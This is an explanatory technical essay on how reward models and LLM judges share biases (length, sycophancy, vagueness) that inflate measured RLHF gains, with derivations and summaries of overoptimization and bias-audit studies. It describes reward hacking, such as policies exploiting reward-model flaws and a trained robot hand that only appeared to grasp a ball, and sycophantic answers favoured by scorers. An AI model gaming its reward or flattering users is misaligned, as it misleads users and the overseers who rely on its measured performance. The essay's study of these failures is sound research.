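# Shared biases between reward models and evaluation judges

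## Reward models, judges and measured gains

Developers of chat assistants train a language model with the help of a *reward model*, which scores the language model's answers. The training procedure adjusts the language model to raise those scores. After training, a second scoring model, the *judge*, compares the new version's answers with the old version's, and the developers report how often the new version wins. Both scorers have faults. Either may, for example, favour a long answer over a short one even when the extra length doesn't help the reader. A *shared bias* is an unwarranted preference that both the reward model and the judge have. Training pushes the language model toward answers that fit this preference, and the judge then favours those answers, so the reported improvement overstates the real one.

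### From a base model to a reward model

A *base model* is a language model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation began with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, plant-variety treaties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, answered in two sentences that Bush was the president and that he served two terms, from January 20, 2001, to January 20, 2009.

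*Post-training* turns the first kind of model into the second. Lambert divides it into instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, in which it learns which answers people prefer; and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Recipes in 2026 chain together many rounds of these. Shared bias is mostly a problem of preference tuning, because a check against a known answer does not depend on how the answer is written.

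Preference tuning starts from *preference pairs*, each consisting of a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which one an annotator chose. For the president prompt, one answer might just name Bush while the other adds the dates of his terms, and the annotator might pick the one with dates. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that set the pattern for later work. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the record of their preferences is noisy.

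The reward model turns these choices into a number. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score, and developers fit it with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $y_1$ leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two.

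Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the formula assigns high probability to the choices the annotators made. Developers do this by minimizing $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, averaged over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. This loss depends on which answer the annotator chose but not on why. A *surface feature* is a measurable property of an answer other than its quality, such as its length, its use of lists or its agreement with the user. If answers with some surface feature win more often than they lose, a score that rises with the feature fits the data better, even if annotators chose those answers for other reasons.

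### Optimizing a policy against the score

The *policy* is the language model under training. It starts as a copy of the instruction-tuned model, and developers then adjust it to maximize the *KL-regularized objective*:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

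The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each possible answer, $D$ is the set of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, so the first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second term penalizes drift from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy's starting point. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures this drift as the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers. It is zero if the policy has not changed and grows as the policy moves further from its starting point. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only accurate for answers similar to those it learned from.

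The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as the starting point of their method:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The president prompt shows how a small $\beta$ can turn a mild preference into a nearly fixed behavior. Suppose the bare answer and the answer with dates are the only two candidates, the starting model gives them equally often, and the reward model scores the answer with dates one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the dates 73% of the time, the same rate at which annotators would choose them. With $\beta = 0.5$ it gives them 88% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.99%. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it does not distinguish between reward for a correct fact and reward for an extra paragraph.

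Developers reach or approximate this optimum in several ways. Ouyang and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO. A popular successor, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the separate reward model: Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then fitted those probabilities directly to the preference pairs. Surface features favoured in the pairs therefore still influence the policy, but there is no separate reward model to inspect. *Best-of-n* involves no training. The developer samples *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, so a larger *n* selects more strongly for whatever the reward model favours. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports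 a similar relationship between the reward model's score and the true score under best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

That relationship breaks down under pressure. *Reward hacking* is the name for what happens when a policy exploits flaws in the reward model and collects reward without the behaviour the reward was meant to capture. It is a case of *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put numbers on the limit. They let a 70-billion-parameter model stand in for true preference, a so-called *gold judge*, and had it label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They then fitted much smaller reward models to those labels and optimized against them. The true gain grew roughly as

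$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the drift from the starting point, measured by the KL divergence. Past the point where $K$ exceeds $\log M$, more optimization buys nothing and may do damage. More data helps, but slowly: if data is the limit, doubling the gain takes about the fourth power of the number of comparisons.

The formula fit very well, both for best-of-n and for direct reweighting of the policy's answers. But the gold judge in this experiment both supplied the labels and scored the results, so any bias it had counted as quality throughout. The formula therefore describes the harm done by learning the judge's preferences from too little data, but not whether those preferences were good.

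### Judges and win rates

Human raters are a slow and expensive way to check whether training improved a model, so most developers now use a strong language model as the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this method. Zheng and colleagues gave the judge a question and two answers and asked which was better. (A judge can also grade a single answer, with or without a reference solution.) A model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins, and 50% means that the judge favored neither model overall. Because judges often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

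Their opening example compares LLaMA-13B, a base model, with Vicuna-13B, which they had fine-tuned from it on conversations. Both models were asked how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA's answer says three times that the money supply will increase, while Vicuna's gives a numbered list explaining the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, the judge, called Vicuna's answer accurate and chose it as "more helpful, relevant, and detailed". Vicuna's answer is better, but its first point wrongly says that bond purchases raise borrowing costs, when they usually lower them.

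Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time across their benchmarks, about as often as humans agreed with each other. This is a good reason to use judges, but it is weak support for any particular win rate because an agreement rate does not show whether the remaining disagreements are random or systematically favor certain kinds of answers. A policy can exploit only a systematic bias, and instructions to the judge may not remove it. The judge prompt from this work, which Lambert reproduces, includes instructions to consider depth and level of detail and, a few lines later, to ignore length. A judge probably cannot fully follow both.

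### One job, two literatures

A reward model and a judge both estimate how good an answer to a prompt is, and both are meant to match human preferences. The reward model's estimates are used to train a model, while the judge's are reported as evaluation results.

In practice, developers also use judges for training and reward models for evaluation. Lambert notes that many now create preference data with judges instead of reward models, under the name of generative reward models. Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model's score to pick their final instruction-tuned models and to choose the example prompt that gave the GPT-3 baseline its best results.

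In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, a position paper from Bloomberg, Gehrmann (2025) argues that the people who build reward models, evaluation metrics and LLM judges mostly do not read each other's work. He collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cited by keywords in the title or abstract, such as "metric", "reward" or "judge". Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to another, while papers on reward models cited other work on rewards almost 40% of the time. Keyword matching is crude, and the sample for LLM-as-a-judge was too small to support much of a conclusion, but the separation between reward models and metrics was still large and held steady from year to year.

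As a result, Gehrmann argues, each field repeats the other's mistakes. In the 2010s, researchers in translation and summarization trained models against automatic metrics. Those metrics counted the words that an output shared with a reference text, and the models learned to produce text that scored well but was not fluent. This was reward hacking, and those researchers had begun to develop remedies before RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the pipeline described above) was applied to language models. Reward models and judges have since turned out to share several weaknesses, including a bias toward longer outputs and toward style over content.

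Gehrmann also ran two small experiments. In the first, he tested a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters on a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the better of two translations. On the hard cases from English into Chinese, the metric was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, so the experiment is evidence that old metrics are worth trying, but hardly evidence that they are better.

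The second experiment bears more directly on shared bias. Gehrmann asked several language models whether a summary was supported by its source article, and all of them tracked the human labels less closely than a metric trained for the task. Yet the two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed on 89% of cases, while human raters agree on only 73%. He thinks this suggests that the two models rely on similar features of the text. The experiment covers only one task, and he acknowledges that quirks in the annotation may have lowered the judges' agreement with the human labels. But if he is right about the shared features, a second judge's agreement with the first may add much less evidence than it seems to.

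Gehrmann recommends that the two fields share methods but not merge. Better data collection, tests for spurious correlations and calibration checks would help both. Using a single scorer for both purposes would not help, because under Goodhart's law a measure loses much of its value as a check on a policy once that policy has trained against it. Gehrmann argues this from principle and does not test it. Keeping the research communities apart also does not make their scorers independent, since two teams that never read each other's work can still fit their models to the same sort of human choices and end up with the same preference for long answers.

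### What a win rate leaves open

An *evaluator* is whatever measures quality, whether a judge, a metric, human raters or a check against known facts. The *measured gain* is the rise in the evaluator's score from before training to after it. The *true gain* is the rise in the quality that the evaluator is supposed to measure.

Ouyang and colleagues found that human raters preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the base model of the same size, 85% of the time. Most of these raters came from the team whose preferences had trained the reward model, so the policy might have learned what this team liked. To check, the researchers hired a second group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The reward model also generalized fairly well to new labelers. When the researchers trained it on the preferences of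 some labelers and tested it on others, it predicted the new labelers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers it was trained on.

That check rules out a preference peculiar to a few dozen contractors, but not one that both groups shared, and the second group came from the same hiring platforms and looked at the same kind of answers. The concern is greater when the judge is a language model because, as Zheng and colleagues note, such models have often been trained with RLHF themselves.

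On the president prompt, any sensible judge would pick Tülu's two sentences over the base model's ramble, and part of that preference is clearly deserved, since Tülu answers and then stops. But the judge might also pick them over a plain "George W. Bush" because they include dates that nobody asked for. If the reward model also rewarded those dates, training may have taught Tülu to include them. How much of a judge's preference for the post-trained model over the base model would remain if the judge didn't share the reward model's biases?

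## How a shared bias raises a measured gain

A judge without the reward model's biases would usually measure a smaller gain. A simple model of training shows how much smaller. It assumes that the reward model and the judge each score an answer as a weighted sum of a few features, with fixed weights. Anyone who knows the weights can calculate how much of a measured gain comes from better answers and how much comes from bias.

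### The shift that training produces

We can describe each answer to a single prompt by its quality $q$, its length $l$ and its sycophancy $s$, meaning how far it agrees with the user whether or not the user is right. The vector $z = (q, l, s)^\top$ contains these three numbers, each measured from the starting model's average. We assume that $z$ follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) across the starting model's answers, with mean zero and covariance matrix $S$. The diagonal of $S$ gives the variance of each feature, and the other entries show how each pair of features varies together.

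The reward model's score is $r = w^\top z$ and the judge's score is $j = v^\top z$, where $w$ and $v$ are lists of weights. Quality has a weight of 1 in both, so the two scores are in the same unit.

The KL-regularized optimum multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. The reward depends only on $z$, so the features of the trained model's answers have the density

$$p^*(z) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12 z^\top S^{-1} z + \tfrac{1}{\beta} w^\top z\Big) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12 \big(z - \tfrac{1}{\beta}Sw\big)^\top S^{-1} \big(z - \tfrac{1}{\beta}Sw\big)\Big)$$

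In the second step, completing the square gives a Gaussian with the same covariance as before but a new mean, $Sw/\beta$. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses the same closed form to prove theorems about attempts to remove a single bias.

Writing $e = (1, 0, 0)^\top$ for an evaluator that scores quality alone, the gains are

$$\text{measured gain} = \frac{v^\top S w}{\beta}, \qquad \text{true gain} = \frac{e^\top S w}{\beta}, \qquad \text{inflation} = \frac{(v-e)^\top S w}{\beta}$$

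The judge's error on an answer is $(v-e)^\top z$, the part of its score that does not come from quality. The inflation is the covariance between this error and the reward model's score across the starting model's answers, divided by $\beta$. A biased judge therefore overstates the gain only if the reward model tends to give high scores to the answers the judge overrates.

### An example with invented weights

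Suppose the three features are independent and have unit variance, so that $S$ is the identity matrix, and let $\beta = 1$. The reward model has weights $(1, 0.5, 0.3)$ and the judge has weights $(1, 0.4, 0.3)$, so both overrate length and sycophancy. Training moves the average answer by $(1, 0.5, 0.3)$. Quality rises by 1.00, but the judge's score rises by $1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 1.29$. The difference of 0.29 is 22% of the measured gain.

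| Scorer | Weights | From quality | From length | From sycophancy | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | (1, 0.5, 0.3) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 1.34 |
| Judge | (1, 0.4, 0.3) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 1.29 |
| Second judge, no length bias | (1, 0, 0.3) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| Quality alone | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The gain measured by the second judge is closer to the true gain but still too high, because that judge shares the reward model's preference for sycophancy. With a judge that had the opposite length bias, a weight of −0.4, the measured gain would be 0.89, which is too low. In practice nobody knows these weights, so developers have to estimate how much of a measured gain is real by using different evaluators' scores.

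Halving $\beta$ doubles every number in the last four columns, so the biased share stays at 22% however hard the developer optimizes. The biased share looks smaller in a win rate. If the judge picks whichever of two answers it scores higher, the trained model beats the starting model 79% of the time, compared with 76% for an evaluator that scored only quality. Individual answers vary a lot around their averages, and the judge's biases add to that variation, which pulls its win rate back toward 50%.

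### When longer answers tend to be worse

Suppose everything else stays the same, but longer answers from the starting model tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.3 between quality and length. Rewarding length then selects against quality, so quality rises by only $1 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$. Length rises by $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.20$, and the gain measured by the judge is $0.85 + 0.08 + 0.09 = 1.02$. The biased share falls to 17%, but the answers are worse than in the first example.

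A developer might try to remove the length bias by training a second reward model that gives length no weight. Optimizing against it would raise quality by 1.00 and make answers shorter. But the judge would subtract points for the lost length and score the gain at 0.97. It would therefore rank the better model below the worse one, and a developer who used the judge's scores to choose between the reward models would keep the biased one.

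This reversal happens for any correlation $\rho$ between −0.4 and 0. Adding length to the reward changes quality in proportion to $\rho$ and the judge's score in proportion to $\rho + 0.4$, where 0.4 is the judge's own weight on length. In this range, quality therefore falls while the judge's score rises.

Checking whether answers have become longer isn't a reliable test for length bias either. At a correlation of −0.5, the reward for length raises average length by as much as the reward for quality lowers it, so average length doesn't change. The length bias still reduces the true gain by a quarter, from 1.00 to 0.75.

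### Errors that only one scorer makes

A *private error* is a mistake that the reward model makes and the evaluator doesn't, or the reverse. The two directions have different effects.

If only the reward model overrates length, training makes answers longer and the judge does not score them higher for it. The measured gain is then accurate, but part of the policy's drift from the starting model only made answers longer without improving them. In the linear-Gaussian model the drift is $K = w^\top S w / 2\beta^2$, or 0.67 in the first example. Training on a reward model that scored only quality would have gained $\sqrt{2K} = 1.16$ for the same drift, compared with the actual 1.00. Aouad and colleagues prove that when true rewards are Gaussian with unit variance, no policy that drifts by $K$ can gain more than $\sqrt{2K}$.

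If only the judge has the bias, training increases the favoured feature only when that feature is correlated with something the reward model favours. Suppose the judge gives tables a weight of 0.4 and the reward model gives them none. If tables are unrelated to everything the reward model favours, they become no more common, and the judge's preference adds noise to individual verdicts without changing the average gain. If tables have a correlation of 0.5 with length, training for length also produces more tables, and the judge's preference adds another 0.10 to the measured gain. Two scorers can therefore inflate a gain together even if they have no biased feature in common, and comparing their lists of biases would not reveal it.

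A bias shared by the reward model and the judge wastes drift, just as an error found only in the reward model does. The judge then also scores the wasted drift as improvement.

Developers often look for reward hacking by comparing the training reward with an independent evaluator's score. If the reward keeps rising and the evaluator's score doesn't, they conclude that the policy is exploiting the reward model. In the linear-Gaussian model, the gap between the two is

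$$\frac{w^\top S w}{\beta} - \frac{v^\top S w}{\beta} = \frac{(w - v)^\top S w}{\beta}$$

A bias that both scorers weight equally cancels out of $w - v$. In the first example, the reward rises by 1.34 and the judge's score by 1.29, a gap of only 0.05, even though the reward overstates the true gain by 0.34. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rises are 13.4 and 12.9. The judge's score seems to confirm nearly all of the rise in reward, but 2.9 of the judge's 12.9 points are bias. A narrow gap is therefore no evidence against shared errors, though a widening one is good evidence of private errors.

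### The gold-model experiment

The standard experiment on this gap comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They wanted to measure how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before true quality suffers. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements required, so they replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, which they called the gold model. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the answer that the gold model scored higher was labeled as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against the smaller reward models, using best-of-n and PPO, and scored the results with both the small model and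 the gold model.

The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, it closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, where it still held. Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

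One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a small reward model, was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with that model and 0.48 with the gold model. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The small model gave it 0.90 and the gold model −0.34. (Results for single prompts are erratic: the best of 30,000, about a pothole, scored well with both.)

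The linear-Gaussian model explains part of this result. Gao and colleagues show that if a reward is the sum of true quality and an independent Gaussian error, quality accounts for a fixed share of any rise in reward, equal to the variance of quality divided by the variance of the reward. In the first example this share is $1/1.34$, or 75%. In this model, the true gain is smaller than the gain in reward but never declines. The researchers attribute the observed decline mostly to optimization producing answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For instance, a reward model that learned from data in which longer answers were always better may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

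Both effects are errors relative to the gold model. Its own biases count as quality here, as they did in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, so the gap between the two curves shows only what the small models failed to copy. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it doesn't include the mismatch between labels and human intent. Their example of such a mismatch is a robotic hand that, after training on human feedback, only appeared to grasp a ball. Asking the same people to evaluate the hand would not have exposed the problem. They also warn that their setting may not transfer to real training because reward models are substantially correlated with one another.

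Later experiments have reused the design. For example, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against language-model judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the design to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fit these win rates too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between drift and win rate, but it did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Unlike the gold model, GPT-4 did not label the training data, so the eventual decline in win rates is evidence that GPT-4 rejects some of what the policies learned. The decline gives no information about preferences GPT-4 shares with the training data.

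### Why comparisons with the base model are exposed

A judge's bias would do little harm if it affected both sides of a comparison equally. For two answers $A$ and $B$, the judge's error in the score difference is $(v-e)^\top(z_A - z_B)$, which averages to zero when the two models have the same average length and sycophancy.

Two post-trained models may come close to this. Suppose both were trained against the reward model in the first example, with the same $\beta$, but one started from a model whose answers were 0.20 higher in quality. Training changed both models by the same amount in length and sycophancy, so the biases cancel and the judge's scores correctly differ by 0.20.

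The starting model has undergone no such shift, so the whole inflation of 0.29 remains when the judge compares it with the post-trained model. More prompts would make the estimate of 1.29 more precise without bringing it closer to 1.00. Running each comparison in both orders removes only the judge's preference for answers in a particular position.

Shared biases cancel in a comparison of two post-trained models only if both models have moved equally far along them, and a developer who compares a new training recipe with an old one usually can't assume that. If one of the models were trained with $\beta = 0.8$ instead of 1, its measured advantage would be 0.32 when its true advantage is 0.25. The inflation is smaller in absolute terms than in the comparison with the starting model, but it is again 22% of the measured difference.

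When the comparison is with a base model, instruction tuning can also change length and format a great deal, and the formula for $Sw/\beta$ does not cover this change. If the example answers used in tuning have the features that the judge overrates, the inflation will be larger than the formula implies. Some of the change will also be real improvement.

### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that scores are linear in the features, that the features are Gaussian, and that everyone agrees on what quality is, none of which is exactly true.

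Real scorers are probably not linear. A judge might favour longer answers up to a page and dislike them after that, while the reward model goes on rewarding length. The bias would then be shared at first but become private once answers passed a page, and the gap between reward and judge would start to widen. A bias that grows with length has the opposite effect. Lamparth and colleagues work out the case where the reward has an added term, $\gamma$ times the square of a feature. If their formula is applied to length in the first example, $\gamma = 0.2$ raises the shift in length from 0.50 to 0.83 and the biased share of the measured gain from 22% to 30%. At $\gamma = 0.5$ there is no optimum, because the reward for extreme length grows as fast as such answers become rare, though a real policy would presumably reach its length limit.

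The Gaussian assumption matters less under light optimization. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an identity that requires neither linear scores nor Gaussian features. For any bounded property $g$ of an answer, such as whether it endorses a user's false belief, the exact change under KL-regularized training is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

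When $g$ is the judge's error, the identity gives the exact inflation. When $\beta$ is large, the right-hand side is approximately $\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)/\beta$, which is the linear-Gaussian result. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar identity for best-of-n, in which a power of the answer's reward rank replaces the exponential.

When $\beta$ is small, a few answers with very high rewards can dominate the covariance and reverse its sign. Suppose half of the starting model's answers are sycophantic. The reward model gives 99% of the sycophantic answers a score of −0.1, the remaining 1% a score of 5, and every other answer a score of 0. Its average score is therefore lower for sycophantic answers, and with $\beta = 10$ their share falls to 49.9%. With $\beta = 1$ their share rises to 70%, although a test of the reward model's average preferences would have predicted a fall.

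The same work describes when a bias does little damage. For a property that an answer either has or lacks, the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that have it. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false claim, training has few such answers to amplify, even if the reward model and the judge both favour them. This result applies to the ideal optimum, which training algorithms only approximate.

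The definition of quality is the hardest of the three assumptions to check. The first example treats all credit for length as a mistake, but readers often want some of the detail that longer answers contain. If a fair evaluator would give length a weight of 0.1, the true gain is 1.05, and 19% of the measured gain of 1.29 is bias. If the judge's weight of 0.4 matches what readers want, the true gain is 1.20, and 7% of the measured gain is bias, all of it from sycophancy. The scores are the same in both cases, so evaluators have to decide how much weight length deserves before they can calculate how much of the measured gain is real.

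## Testing a reward model and a judge for the same biases

A developer can test a reward model or a judge for a bias by changing one feature of an answer, leaving the rest alone, and comparing the scores. If a padded version scores higher than the plain one, the scorer rewards length. Running the same pairs through the reward model and the judge shows which features both reward, and human votes on those pairs show whether people reward them too.

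### Rewriting an answer and rewriting it back

Ordinary preference data can't isolate the effect of one feature, because features occur together. Longer answers tend to contain more facts, so a correlation between length and score might come from the length or from the facts. The tests therefore use *counterfactual pairs*, two versions of one answer that differ mainly in a single feature. A language model rewrites answers to create these pairs.

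When the rewriting model lengthens an answer, however, it may also fix a typo or smooth an awkward phrase, and the score difference between the original and the rewrite would then include the effect of those repairs. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting twice and comparing the two rewrites. The first rewrite adds the feature, and the second removes it from the first. Both come from the same model, so the effects of its incidental changes mostly cancel. For length, sentiment, complexity and helpfulness, single and double rewrites gave significantly different estimates of how much the feature affected reward models' scores.

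The full procedure has five steps:

1. Collect prompts and generate an answer to each.
2. Rewrite each answer so that one feature grows, then rewrite the result so that the feature shrinks again.
3. Score both versions with the reward model, and ask the judge which version is better.
4. Show both versions to several people and take the majority vote.
5. Repeat with the next feature.

The resulting pairs form the *audit set*, a fixed collection of answers for testing scorers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, summarize the outcome in two numbers. For pair $i$ of $N$, let $\Delta s_i$ be the reward model's score for the version with more of the feature minus its score for the other version. Let $h_i$ be 1 if the human majority preferred the version with more of the feature, and 0 otherwise. Then

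$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. For a judge, which outputs a choice and not two scores, the choice takes the place of $\Delta s_i > 0$.

The *skew rate* is how often a scorer picks the version with more of the feature, and the *miscalibration rate* is how often it disagrees with the human majority. An ideal scorer has a miscalibration rate of zero and the same skew rate as humans, which isn't necessarily 50%.

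A scorer can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them on individual pairs. Suppose people prefer the longer version in 50 of 100 pairs, and so does the reward model. Miscalibration is zero if these are the same 50 pairs and 100% if they are the other 50. If the scorer's choices are independent of people's, the expected miscalibration is $a(1-h) + h(1-a)$, where $a$ is the scorer's skew and $h$ is the human skew. A miscalibration rate is hard to interpret without this chance level.

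### Five features, four reward models and three judges

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure (list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 prompts for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, they took one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated prompts that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, most of them written by people. GPT-4o produced all the answers and rewrites.

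Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the pairs. All four were trained on the same preference data, so they count as fewer than four independent observations. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people also voted on each pair. Paid online workers in the United States and the United Kingdom voted on four of the features, and the researchers voted on vagueness because the questions required expertise.

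| Feature | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Reward models' miscalibration | Judges compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% | less disagreement than on length or vagueness |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | below 44% | among the largest disagreements |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | above 50% | less disagreement than on length or vagueness |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | above 50% | among the largest disagreements, with a higher skew |
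| Sycophancy | slightly below humans' | about 50% | 40.6% | skew of 75–85% |

(The ceiling for length follows from the reward models' average miscalibration of 39.4% over the five features.)

Length and vagueness are the clearest candidates for shared bias, because reward models and judges both depart from human votes on them. For jargon, skews of 47.5% and 20.9% would produce a miscalibration of 49% if the reward models' choices were unrelated to people's. The actual rate was above 50%, so the reward models' choices did not help predict which jargon-filled answers people would accept. Across all five features, a feature's presence correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with human votes.

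Reward models and judges differ most on sycophancy. The judges picked the more agreeable version 75–85% of the time, people about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often than people. In the linear-Gaussian model, this is closer to a private error of the judges, which raises a measured gain only if sycophancy increases along with something the reward model favours. But skew records only which version scored higher, not by how much, so it would miss a reward model like the one in the previous section, which gives very large rewards to a few sycophantic answers.

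Part of the miscalibration on length and sycophancy is probably due to noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues drop ties and fully split votes, count a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, and report average agreement of 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. These figures imply that all three voters agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Three coin flips would all match 25% of the time, although the comparison is rough because voters could also declare a tie. Even a perfect scorer would often disagree with majorities this noisy.

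The evidence for the skews is stronger. Humans preferred the sycophantic response in 50% of 85 usable pairs, with a sampling error of about 11 points, and the judges' rate is well outside that range. Random voting would also pull the human rate toward 50%, so people's real preference may be further from even. The voters agreed far more often on vagueness, but they were the researchers and knew what they were testing.

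The rewrites are also imperfect. In a sample pair for length, the short version states that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and cortisol levels, so it contains more information and jargon as well as more words. For structure, the appendix has the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing lists should be. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that prompt, some of the "unstructured" answers kept their lists.

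### Biases that other tests have found

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four recent ones and one from 2023. Most of the questions had known answers, so no human votes were needed to identify a mistake: a reward model was wrong if it scored a wrong answer above a right one.

Fein and colleagues tested for length bias with school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer averaging about 171 words, and a padded correct answer averaging about 477 words. The older reward model chose the short correct answer over the wrong one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, but it chose the padded one 83.7% of the time. All four recent models did worse when the correct answer was padded, and one model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to training data that developers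 had curated to remove the preference for length.

A developer therefore can't assume that a reward model favours long answers just because earlier reward models did. If the reward model penalizes length while the judge rewards it, the measured gain will be too low, as with the negative length weight in the previous section.

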